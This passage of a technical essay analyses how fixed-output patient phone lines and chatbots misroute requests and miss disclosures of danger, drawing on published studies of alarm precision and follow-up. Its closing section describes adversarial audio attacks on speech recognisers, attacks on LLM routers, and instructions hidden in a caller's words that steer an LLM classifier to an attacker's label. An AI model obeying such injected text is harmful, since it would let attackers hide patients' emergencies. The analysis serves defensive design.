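Playing two approved messages in a row can also create a combination that nobody has reviewed. A library of 40 messages has 780 possible pairs, and some contradict each other, such as "Some redness is normal" and "Please come to the eye clinic today". Clinicians can review the likely pairs, or the line can play only the more urgent message and pass the other request to a person.

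### Earlier turns, other patients and old messages

People leave out words that they have already said in earlier turns. After asking about this year's cholesterol, a user may type only "And last year?" For incomplete questions like this, Kim and colleagues' system copies slot values from the previous turn. It classifies complete compound questions without using earlier turns, because these sometimes made it misread a new question as a follow-up. On a telephone line, if a patient reports pain in the left eye and then says "The other one's red", a rule that simply copies the eye from the previous turn would wrongly record redness in the left eye.

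Long conversations and ambiguous dates cause similar errors. CareConnect, an LLM agent that books appointments, failed 56 of 680 invented scenarios in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026). In 18 of those failures, the conversation had run past six turns and the agent had lost track of something the user said earlier. Another 11 involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. Reading back "Friday the 11th" would settle the date, and people can approve every version of that template in advance.

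A message can also suit the request but not the patient. Healink, a system for discharged hospital patients in China, tries to prevent this by first labelling the patient as a child or adult and noting pregnancy and serious allergies. Later steps use these labels as constraints (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*). The constraints can keep adult advice from reaching a child, but a wrong label can affect every later choice.

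Healink also compares each question with the patient's record and ends the session if the question seems to concern somebody else, such as a child patient's grandparent. It does the same if the symptoms don't fit the known diagnosis or the patient mentions a drug that isn't on the prescription. Ending the session could deny help to the patients who most need it, because a new complication often doesn't fit the old diagnosis. Healink sends obvious emergencies to a clinician first, but a cataract patient with a swollen calf might get only an explanation of why the session has ended. Passing such mismatches to a person would be safer.

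Outdated content is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues note that every new capability requires people to update both the list of intents and the routing table. Suppose a clinic shortens its course of eye drops from four weeks to two. The writers add a corrected message, but nobody changes the table, so patients keep hearing the old one. An expiry date on each message would prompt a review, and a short program could list every message that no routing rule can select.

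### Notices, fallbacks and hand-offs

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, found that the agents' most common safety shortcoming was leaving out crisis resources. The agents, which compose their own replies, recognised suicidal thoughts but did not give 988, the US crisis line number. A fixed-output system can include the number in the approved message, so the user receives it whenever the system chooses the right message.

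A legally required notice, such as a warning that the line records calls, is harder to guarantee because it applies to the whole call. Callers may talk over the notice if it is in the greeting, and transferred callers may never hear it. A better rule is to prevent the line from asking its first routine question until the notice has played in full. Engineers can test this rule without any learned component, but an emergency must be able to override it.

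Fallbacks can fail by repeating. Healink allows at most five steps between its components per user turn, and CareConnect allows at most ten cycles of reasoning and tool use. These limits stop the software from looping before it replies, but the user can still get the same useless reply turn after turn, as happened to the Tessa user stuck in the crisis module. Preventing this requires counting repeats across turns.

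Suppose an automated phone line fails to recognize 10% of answers. If the failures were random, only 1 caller in 1,000 would have three failures in a row on the same question. If they all came from the same tenth of callers, perhaps because of accent or slurred speech, the figure would be 1 in 10. Evidence on speech recognition suggests the second pattern is closer to the truth, so the line should transfer a caller to a person after one or two failed attempts.

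A hand-off protects the patient only if someone acts on it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses the shift handover. Every component could pass its own tests, and still nobody would contact the patient.

In the ENABLE trial, people with early breast cancer reported symptoms in an app, and their reports could trigger alerts to their care team. *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration* reports that staff documented contact with the patient after 339 of 583 acknowledged alerts (58.1%). Staff may have made some contacts without recording them, and some of the other 244 alerts may not have needed one. But a service that counted every acknowledged alert as a patient reached would have considerably overstated the protection it provided.

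Aftab also analysed a telephone system, given the pseudonym Hinata, that NHS hospitals use after cataract surgery. A clinical supervisor can enter the patient's symptoms, which override the automated result. Aftab lists three ways this can fail: the supervisor enters nothing, enters something too early, or enters the wrong thing. Aftab recommends a warning on the supervisor's screen when an entry is overdue. The supervisor works partly from the displayed transcript, so a recognition error could mislead both the software and the supervisor.

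On the surgical follow-up line, the software should set a deadline for keeping the promise "A nurse will ring you today". If nobody has recorded a call by late afternoon, it should alert a second person. The message should also give patients a number to ring if they hear nothing.

### Which check runs first

Urgent statements can come during any of these steps, so designers often put a safety check before all other routing. Four systems do this in different ways.

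| System | First check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot in the 2023 trial | Learned classifier for intent to harm oneself or others | Offers helplines and keeps the message from the LLM |
| CareConnect | Hand-written patterns in English and Arabic for emergencies and requests for medical advice | Sends a fixed reply |
| Healink | Hard-coded emergency triggers | Passes the patient to a clinician |
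| Kim and colleagues' system | Hand-written patterns for personal identifiers and attempts to manipulate the LLM | Sends a fixed refusal |

Healink's response is the strongest if a clinician is available, since the other systems leave it to the user to seek help. CareConnect handled 144 of 150 safety scenarios correctly, but the 150 scenarios mixed emergencies with requests for diagnosis and medical advice. The checkup system's first filter protects privacy and the software, and none of the system's 29 intents is specifically for emergencies. As described, the system would refuse a message that contained both an identity number and a report of chest pain. Checking for emergencies before privacy would avoid that.

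The check also has to cover every utterance, including answers to administrative questions. Hinata establishes who the patient is before it asks about symptoms. If a phone line that used this order checked for emergencies only during the symptom questions, a caller who answered "What is your date of birth?" with "I can't see anything" would hear the question again. For compound requests, the check should run on the whole utterance before the software splits it or discards any part.

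If one check takes priority over everything else, so do its false alarms, and one from Tessa's crisis module derailed a conversation this way. A line should therefore save its place before it responds to an alarm, so that it can resume if the caller says there is no emergency. Running the check first does not make it better at detecting danger. If it misses an emergency, the call goes on to ordinary routing, where the line may treat it as a question about dressings.

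## Disclosures the system fails to notice

A missed disclosure occurs when a user says something that calls for action and no action follows. Suppose a surgical follow-up line asks, "Is anyone helping you at home?" and the patient answers, "My husband, when he's not in one of his rages. The wound's fine." The classifier labels this "has no problems", and the line plays a message about keeping the wound dry. The message suits the wound, but the patient has also hinted at abuse, and nobody will ask about it.

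A missed disclosure is harder to notice than a misrouted request. Someone who asks about driving and hears about dressings knows that something went wrong and can ask again. But a caller may disclose something without asking for anything, and the reply can be polite, accurate and on topic. The harm comes from the service's failure to act on the disclosure, and the log looks like that of a successful call because the caller doesn't complain or repeat themselves.

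A disclosure can get lost at four points.

| Where it gets lost | On the follow-up line | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not transcribed | The patient murmurs the remark about rages and the recogniser drops it | "The wound's fine" |
| Not detected | The transcript is right but the detector raises no alarm | The patient's words, if anyone reads them |
| Graded too low | The detector raises an alarm and marks it "routine" | An alarm at the bottom of a queue |
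| Nobody acts | An urgent alarm arrives on a Saturday, when no nurse is on duty | An unanswered alarm |

A better detector can't recover words that are missing from the transcript, and it doesn't help patients if nobody responds to its alarms. The share of disclosures that lead to help matters more to patients than the detector's recall, and it is always lower.

### Why most alarms are false

With 90% recall, the invented line's detector finds 450 of the year's 500 disclosures and misses 50. If its false alarm rate is 2% instead of the earlier 1%, the other 99,500 calls produce 1,990 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real is

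450 / (450 + 1,990) = 18%

Staff would get almost seven alarms a day, more than five of them false. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take about 330 hours a year.

Published detectors have the same problem. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's general moderation model with a crisis detector from the health technology company Verily, which is an LLM with detailed clinical instructions. The comparison used Verily's own set of 1,800 messages written by language models, half of them crises, and 794 messages from a public Nvidia dataset. This table applies the measured rates to the invented line.

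| Detector and test set | Disclosures found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's, on Verily's messages | 495 | 5 | 796 | 38% |
| Verily's, on Nvidia's messages | 491 | 9 | 14,030 | 3% |
| OpenAI's, on Verily's messages | 210 | 290 | 100 | 68% |
| OpenAI's, on Nvidia's messages | 441 | 59 | 10,050 | 4% |

Verily's detector kept its high recall on the unfamiliar messages, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. A helpline that bought it based on the first row of the table could get 38 false alarms a day instead of two. OpenAI's model has the best precision in the table because it left more than half of the crises in Verily's set unflagged, some of which were outside the categories it was built to flag.

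The 99% recall in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because 91.1% of the crisis messages in Verily's set stated the danger outright. A detector could reach 91% recall without catching a single ambiguous message. Verily funded the study and employs most of the team.

The table treats each call as a single message, but real calls are longer. If the detector has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm on each utterance and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-utterance call is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or 7.7%. That would mean about 7,700 calls with false alarms a year instead of 796. Designers need to measure the rate per call because it determines the staff's workload.

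### Thresholds and the people who review alarms

False alarms push designers to raise the threshold. Suppose that lowering it would find 25 of the 50 missed disclosures but double the false alarms. Only 25 of the 2,015 extra alarms would be real, or about 1 in 80, compared with roughly 1 in 5 of the original alarms. A manager with two nurses could easily reject that change. The nurses may also start to skim, since most of the alarms they open are false.

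This has happened in practice. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that writes its own replies. An LLM judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

In the first batch of 10,000 conversations, a flag on any one of the four readings sent a conversation for review. The psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276 they read (84%). They could not sustain that workload, so the team required three flags out of four for the second batch, and the share of reviews that found neither fell to 33 of 68 (49%). The stricter rule probably did little harm in this case, since none of the 318 first-batch conversations with only one or two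 flags involved a user at risk who had received no crisis resources. A service that never reviews conversations just below its threshold could not know whether it was missing such users.

A fixed-output system can send fewer alarms to nurses by asking some callers an approved question first. A high score can still bring in a person at once, while a middling score triggers a question such as "Do you feel safe at home? Press 1 for yes or 2 for no." Most of the callers behind the extra 2,015 alarms would then spend a few seconds answering it. Using the keypad also keeps the person a patient is afraid of from overhearing the answer.

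### Hints and gradual disclosures

People often hold back what worries them most. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. A detector that works on plain statements may therefore miss concerns that many people express less directly.

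In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, the language model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) also found that models handled explicit statements but had difficulty with indirect ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported the same pattern in 300 role plays that clinicians designed for Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice on this problem. The six models Mpathic tested did even worse on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous behavior as dieting or fitness.

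A system can fail to acknowledge even a fairly direct disclosure. The model tested in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) acknowledged the risk in its first reply to 85% of prompts about past self-injury but only 27% of prompts about past suicidal thoughts.

Most of these figures are based on models' replies, and a model may detect a hint without mentioning it. The same model might therefore find more if detection were its only task. The direction is consistent across the studies, though, and the detector in a fixed-output system is often smaller and weaker than the models tested.

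A related problem is that people may reveal their distress a little at a time. Peart and colleagues isolated this problem in nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, which they wrote with three mental health support workers in London. Each scenario used the same everyday conversation of 21 messages, with requests such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. Five cues, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", appeared either together in the last message or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The support workers decided how strongly a good reply should respond in each case, and an LLM judge then graded the replies to the last message.

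| Model | Suggested support: cues together | Cues spread out | Met the workers' standard: cues together | Cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

The columns on suggesting support are more relevant for a detector because they show whether the model reacted usefully to the danger. Spreading out the cues only slightly reduced how often the Claude models suggested support, but it cut Grok 4.3's rate by more than half. The support workers barely changed their expectations, so they did not regard the scattered cues as less serious. The test may be somewhat harsh, since a model got no credit if it suggested help at message 11 but did not repeat the suggestion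 at message 21. The team also ran the models without the extra instructions and safety classifiers that commercial products add.

A detector that scores each utterance separately does badly here, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 1 caller in 200 is at risk, so the odds are 1 to 199, and each of the five cues is four times as common among callers at risk as among the rest. One cue raises the odds to 4 to 199, a probability of 2%, which is too low for any sensible alarm threshold. All five cues together raise the odds to 1,024 (4⁵) to 199, a probability of 84%.

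Multiplying like this assumes the cues are independent. Poor sleep and poor appetite tend to occur together, and both are common after an operation, so the true figure on a surgical line would be much lower. The designers can still keep a running score across the whole call and the patient's earlier calls, instead of starting from zero at every utterance.

A running score may reach the threshold late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test built from Chinese group chats, found that models recognised the highest-risk cases poorly until they had seen most of the conversation. A phone line that asks only five questions may end the call before the caller has said enough to reach the threshold.

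In one case from the Ash audit, a user described a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote in the code alone, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. The model writing Ash's replies interpreted the symbols correctly, which was possible only with the earlier conversation, and gave the user crisis resources.

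Across the 20,000 conversations, the psychologists confirmed 80 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The reply-writing model, Ash's second safeguard, gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. That is 85% of the confirmed cases if all 456 were real, and a smaller share if some were false alarms. Most of the team works for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, but this result is unfavourable to the company's classifier.

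A system with fixed replies doesn't use a model to write them, so it lacks that way of catching disclosures its classifier misses. It can get much of the same protection by having an LLM process the whole conversation after each turn and output only "alarm" or "no alarm". The user never sees this output, so the replies stay fixed.

### How a definition limits the search

A detector learns to flag what its designers told labellers to mark in the training data. In the 2023 Woebot trial, the rules-based and generative versions used the same classifier for concerning language. Campellone and colleagues published the labelling rule, under which a message counted as concerning if the user expressed "clear intent to harm themselves or others" or referred to such action "in the recent past".

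These invented messages show what a literal reading of the rule takes in.

| Message | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to end my life tonight" | Yes | Clear intent |
| "I hurt myself on Sunday" | Yes | Recent action |
| "I wouldn't mind not waking up" | No | No clear intent |
| "My son pushed me down the stairs" | No | The user is the victim |
| "I can't stop shaking since the new tablets" | No | A side effect, not an intention |

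The rule is narrow because a wider one would produce more false alarms. Even with the narrow rule, about 25% of people using the generative version and 17% of those using the rules-based version set off the classifier at least once in two weeks, although the trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent. Campellone and colleagues did not report how many of those alarms were real. They also did not describe any search for disclosures the classifier missed, so the trial gives no estimate of the classifier's recall.

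A narrow definition can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose that only 200 of the follow-up line's 500 disclosures fit the definition, and the detector finds 190 of those and none of the others. Its developers can truthfully report 95% recall, but the line misses 310 disclosures and finds only 38% of those that need action. Readers should therefore ask for the labelling rule behind any recall figure.

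Some laws have a similar gap. According to Peart and colleagues, California requires developers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and New York requires reasonable efforts to detect them. Neither law covers distress that emerges indirectly over a conversation, so a service could comply with both and still overlook the patient whose husband flies into rages.

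How broad the definition should be also depends on the response. A Woebot user who set off the classifier could choose to view a list of helplines. In a note to their 2023 statement, Gallagher and Srinivasan said that nobody at the company reviewed data on concerning language in real time to intervene. If the only response is a list of telephone numbers, a false alarm does the user very little harm, which is an argument for a broader definition than Woebot's.

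### A suicidal disclosure labelled "Risk Level: None"

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran the most detailed outside test of how mental health apps grade danger. For its May 2026 assessment, researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps. Some test users disclosed a danger in a single message, some revealed it gradually, and some took it back afterwards. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts.

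These apps also generate text, so the assessment provides little evidence about the safety of approved messages. Its findings on recognising and grading danger apply more directly, because a fixed-output system has to make the same classifications.

Alongside, a chatbot that US schools give to pupils, alerts staff when a pupil seems to be in danger and assigns the conversation a risk level. It labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". The assessment that reports this case also calls it a "clinically significant student alert", but doesn't say what the test pupil wrote. A school counsellor with forty alerts to read would probably open that one last, if at all. The label is worse than a blank field because it gives the counsellor a reason not to look.

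The same app, Alongside, did well in other tests. When researchers simulated a crisis on each of their three Alongside accounts, a person followed up with the pupil's guardian and the school. The same happened with Sonar, where human coaches send every message and AI only suggests wording. Common Sense Media says that both products got a person on the phone within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, though it describes the timing in detail only for Sonar.

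The consumer apps had no such backup, and they often missed signs that built up over a conversation. When one test user described signs of an eating disorder, Wysa started its crisis procedure only after the user named a laxative. Wysa also made it easy to withdraw a disclosure. When it detects a possible crisis, it offers several buttons, including one that reads "You misunderstood". Testers who pressed it could move straight to another topic, and the app kept no record that anything worrying had come up.

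The button for dismissing an alarm is hard to design, because most alarms are false and users need a way to say so. One user got stuck in Tessa's crisis module because it had no good exit. With a better exit, the system would show one more approved question before returning to the conversation, and it would keep the alarm on record so that a second hint later would count for more.

Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, replied that the consumer app is "a bounded, evidence-based self-help tool for adults" and not a crisis service, as Malinsky reported in *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*. Aggarwal added that the review had not covered Wysa's separate product for children, and that the company had fixed some of the faults, including one that made the app lose users' safety plans. But Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13 and the app doesn't ask how old they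 are, which weakens the defence that it is for adults. Alongside told Malinsky that it had already implemented the recommendations, but Common Sense Media had not confirmed the changes when it published.

The assessment doesn't give the total number of disclosures tested on each product, so it can't show how often Alongside grades a disclosure too low or how often Wysa misses one. Researchers also wrote the test messages with particular dangers in mind. The assessment does show that these failures happen in products children use today, which is reason enough to look for them elsewhere.

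Other systems also struggle to grade risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts about the highest and lowest levels of risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Mistaking the type of danger can matter as much as misjudging its severity. Verily's detector made at least one error in the category of danger, such as abuse or self-harm, for 88 of the 898 messages it flagged as crises. In a fixed-output system, such an error could send a victim of violence the message approved for someone with an eating disorder.

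Clinicians struggle with these grades as well. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Such judgements can still be useful. Staff grade most patients as low risk, so most deaths can come from that group even if each patient in it is safer than average. But a low grade is a poor reason to do nothing. It is safer to have a person respond whatever the grade, and to use the grade only to decide how quickly.

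### Alarms that don't lead to help

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a wellbeing chatbot that writes its own replies, and followed alarms through to the people who triggered them. In the second phase, alarms came from either a standard questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts or an LLM that read each transcript after the conversation ended.

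Every alarm reached the clinical team, and clinicians first tried to contact the person after 11.5 minutes on average. They never spoke or exchanged messages with 99 of the 172 people concerned (57.6%), despite repeated calls, emails and texts.

The questionnaire detected one participant's risk at the start of the study, but nobody could reach them. It raised another alarm 30 days later, and the participant answered a text, described current suicidal thoughts and said they had made concrete plans. The clinician arranged for local services to check on them in person.

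In a separate test, the detector raised an alarm for all 58 conversations in which experts had identified active suicidal thoughts, and for only 2 of 309 comparison conversations. The team had left borderline cases out of the comparison group, which makes a low false alarm rate easier to achieve. They also looked for missed disclosures in the study itself and found none. However, they searched only the conversations of people who had set off an alarm or reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, so they could not have found a missed disclosure by someone who had done neither.

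The timing of alarms showed a gap in weekend staffing. Clinicians were available around the clock on five days a week. The team scheduled the questionnaires for those hours, but a service cannot schedule when users will disclose something in conversation. Only 3 of 234 questionnaire alarms (1.3%) came at the weekend, compared with 8 of 50 alarms from conversations (16%).

The follow-up line's detector finds 450 of the 500 disclosures, a recall of 90%. Suppose it grades 30 of those too low for anyone to ring back, and nurses reach 42.4% of the other 420 patients, as in the Sona study. Nurses would then speak to 178 patients, or 36% of the people who disclosed something.

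The Sona figure may be too pessimistic for patients who are expecting a call from their hospital, since Sona's participants had joined an online study and several were surprised that a human called at all. On a telephone line, unlike in Sona, the patient is already on the phone when the alarm goes off, so transferring the call immediately avoids having to reach them later. This requires the detector to run during the call and someone to be available to answer.

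Users who don't answer the phone may still return to the software. In the Sona study, 55 of the 99 people clinicians never reached talked to the chatbot again. A fixed-output system could greet such a user with an approved message that immediately offers to connect them with a person.

Sona's results also support asking people directly. The questionnaire item produced more than four times as many alarms as the conversations, although some people who tick such an item turn out not to be in danger. A fixed-output line is well suited to asking one approved question that people answer by keypad. People can deny what they are feeling, so the question supplements the detector rather than replacing it.

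### Side effects and disputed payments

Outside mental health, a missed disclosure can cause a company to breach a legal duty. Suppose a drug company runs a chatbot that reminds patients to take their tablets, and a patient types, "Done, but I've been fainting since I started these." A classifier that only detects whether the patient took the tablet will label this "dose taken", and the company won't know it has received a report of a possible side effect.

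Under US Food and Drug Administration rules, drug companies must report a serious, unexpected side effect within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The European Union allows 15 days for serious cases and 90 for others, and under European Medicines Agency guidance, companies should screen the websites and digital media they manage for such reports. A message to the company's own chatbot would very probably count as received, even if no employee had read it.

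A valid report needs four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Once the detector has flagged the fainting, the chatbot can ask approved questions to collect whatever is missing. It should not ask the patient to decide whether the tablets caused the fainting, because a suspicion is enough.

Banks face a similar problem with disputed payments. A customer writes, "I don't recognise this $80 charge", and the chatbot replies with the date and the shop's name. That answers a question about the transaction, but the customer may have been reporting an error. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a customer can report an error orally or in writing, without using the word "dispute", generally within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer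 if it provisionally refunds the money.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that banks' chatbots may fail to recognise when customers are invoking their rights under federal law. Its official commentary on Regulation E lets a bank require customers to report errors to a particular telephone number or address, but only if the bank has reasonable procedures for referring customers who report them another way. If a chatbot mistakes such a report for a question, it won't refer the customer.

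Staff have days to meet these duties, whereas a suicidal patient may have only minutes. Designers can use the extra time by pairing a fast detector that checks each message as it arrives with a slower one that has a much lower threshold and rereads the day's transcripts overnight. Staff can then still report the fainting or open the dispute before the deadline. The overnight check would also find some at-risk patients whom the follow-up line missed during the day, though too late for some of them.

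## Deliberately misleading inputs

All the failures described so far can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. The attacker can gain control over which approved message a fixed-output system sends, which action it takes and which alarms it fails to raise, but can't make it write anything new.

A single reply can still do no more harm than the worst message in the library, but an attacker can aim for that message. Suppose 3 of the surgical follow-up line's 40 messages would be dangerous for a patient who is bleeding. An error that picked a message at random would send one of those three 7.5% of the time, while a successful attacker would make the system send one every time.

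### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Access needed | Worst result | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | An ordinary call or chat | The service takes an action the user isn't entitled to, or misses a danger the user is hiding | The user, other patients or the service |
| Someone whose audio reaches the microphone | A loudspeaker or a voice near the phone | A disclosure never reaches the transcript | The patient |
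| Someone who plants text | Write access to something the classifier reads, such as a referral letter | An urgent case gets a routine label | Every patient whose file contains the text |
| Someone who corrupts training data | A way to add logged conversations or change their labels | The retrained detector ignores some disclosures | Any later caller |

A user can lie to get the output they want. A patient who wants stronger painkillers can claim to be in agony, and the classifier will correctly label this "reports pain". A more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent this, and a nurse might believe the patient too.

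*RL-ADA* (2026) describes training a bank's dialogue agent against a simulated customer that learns to mislead it. The agent's 78 intents lead to only 6 actions. For example, an unrecognised charge and a missing refund both open a dispute, so a customer gains nothing by passing one off as the other. Designers can therefore focus on the boundaries between intents that lead to different actions.

The person near the microphone may not need any technology to mislead the system either. An abusive husband, for example, can answer the questions himself or stand close enough to keep the patient from talking.

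An attacker can plant text only if the classifier reads something besides the caller's words. The follow-up line's classifier reads only the transcript. If its designers also gave an LLM the patient's referral letter to help it interpret vague answers, anyone who could edit the letter could plant text in it to try to influence the label.

### How a small change can alter the label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Let x be a recording, as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the label the system gives it. The attacker looks for a change d such that

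f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, which researchers often measure as the largest change to any single number. The bound e is small enough that a listener would still hear the same words. In a targeted attack, f(x + d) must also equal a label the attacker chose. A universal attack uses the same d for many recordings, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the caller will say.

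A simplified calculation shows why such a change can work when random noise of the same volume does not. Suppose a model takes 10,000 numbers, a little over a second of telephone audio, multiplies each by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every number changes by 0.001 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001. An attacker who knows the model can change every number in the direction that raises the total, which then moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times as far. Real recognisers are more complicated than a sum, but one that copes well with background noise may still have little protection against an attack.

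Text has no numerical values to adjust slightly, so researchers limit the change in other ways, for example by allowing only synonyms. They also have to check that the correct answer stays the same. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discarded 28% of its 7,802 candidate attacks after such a review. Its main target was Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. Rewording the input or reordering the options reversed at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 0.17% for resending the same request.

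Heavier disguises mislead models more often. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) describes disguising maths problems as programming tasks. GPT-5 recognised only 64% of the most heavily disguised problems as maths, and the programming vocabulary also misled small trained classifiers.

### Attacks on speech recognisers

Researchers were attacking voice assistants long before LLMs became common. In 2018 they could make a speech recogniser output any sentence they chose, but they had to build a new sound for each recording and line it up exactly. Another early attack hid commands in ultrasound, which microphones pick up but people can't hear. By 2024, a 0.64-second sound could make Whisper transcribe nothing more than 97% of the time, though only in audio files.

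An attack that works as an audio file may fail when played aloud in a room, because the loudspeaker, the walls and the microphone all distort the sound. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) tested attacks both as files and played aloud, using sounds of about one second placed before or between a person's sentences. One type of sound adds a phrase to the start of the transcript, and the other replaces the whole transcript. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) played attacks from a portable speaker to a laptop.

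Two other studies tested models that take in audio directly. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes sounds that make such a model write nothing. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues mixed hidden commands into a user's speech to see whether AI agents would obey them.

| Effect of the attack | Success as a file | Success through the air |
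|---|---|---|
| Adds a phrase to the transcript (Liu and colleagues, *GhostPrefix*) | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| Replaces the transcript (Liu and colleagues, *GhostPrefix*) | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Produces a chosen sentence (Protopopov) | – | 40% |
| Silences the Granite-Speech model (*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks*) | 98.5% | – |
| Makes Gemini 3 Pro follow a hidden command (Liu and colleagues, *Piggybacking on Perception*) | 69.1% | Small trials only |

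The high success rates through the air came from favourable conditions. In the indoor *GhostPrefix* tests, the loudspeaker stood 10 or 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. In a moving car, success fell to between 73% and 83%. The attackers also had full access to the recogniser's parameters, which anyone can get for an open model such as Whisper. *GhostPrefix* does not show that the sounds work on closed commercial recognisers. The sounds imitated phone notifications and car horns, and listeners rated them less natural than real ones (2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, against 4.1).

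Protopopov's 40% success rate is the best of eight set-ups and comes from only ten playbacks, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. That attack took 11.5 hours to compute and still sounded like noise.

Garbling a transcript is easier than controlling it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 78.23% for 100 attacked utterances played through the air in one indoor set-up, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered versions. On the follow-up line, a transcript that bad would probably trigger the fallback. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) studies a more dangerous kind of attack, which suppresses only part of what someone says. The line can detect an empty transcript and repeat the question, but "The wound's fine" looks complete even if the patient said something else first.

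In all three loudspeaker experiments, a laptop or phone recorded the sound directly. An ordinary telephone call removes most sound above about 3.4 kHz, which could weaken an attack that wasn't designed for telephone calls.

### More components, more points of attack

In a system that passes each component's output to the next, an attacker can choose which component to target. Suppose an attack on any one of three components succeeds 10% of the time. If the attacker tries all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

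An attack on one component can also deliver an attack on the next. In a *GhostPrefix* demonstration, someone asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the attack sound. The recogniser inserted an instruction to answer wrongly into the transcript, and the LLM that read it named Albuquerque. In another demonstration, a note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, although nobody had said so. The same method could feed an attacker's words to an LLM that classifies patients' answers.

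Some services add a learned router, which sends easy inputs to a cheap model and hard ones to a better, more expensive model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that attacks on four such routers succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes pieces of text that push a query to the expensive model whatever its topic, and these also worked on commercial routers. Such attacks mainly harm the company that pays for the expensive model. Pushing inputs the other way could harm patients, because the weaker model would then have to interpret the most difficult messages.

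### Instructions hidden in an utterance

An LLM classifier reads the designers' instructions and the user's words as one stretch of text. It has learned to follow instructions, but it can't reliably tell which ones came from the designers. A user can therefore make a label more probable by telling the classifier to choose it or by claiming that it is correct.

Restricting the output to a fixed list removes only the answers that aren't on the list. One common way to do this is to divide the probability of each allowed label by the total for all k allowed labels:

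P(label i) = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)

Suppose a patient is bleeding, but a hidden instruction leads the model to assign probabilities of 0.60 to "has no problems", 0.30 to "reports bleeding" and 0.10 to text that is not a label. The restriction discards that text, which raises the probability of "has no problems" to 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. The restriction prevents the model from revealing its instructions, insulting the patient or inventing a label, but the model can still choose the attacker's label because that label is on the list.

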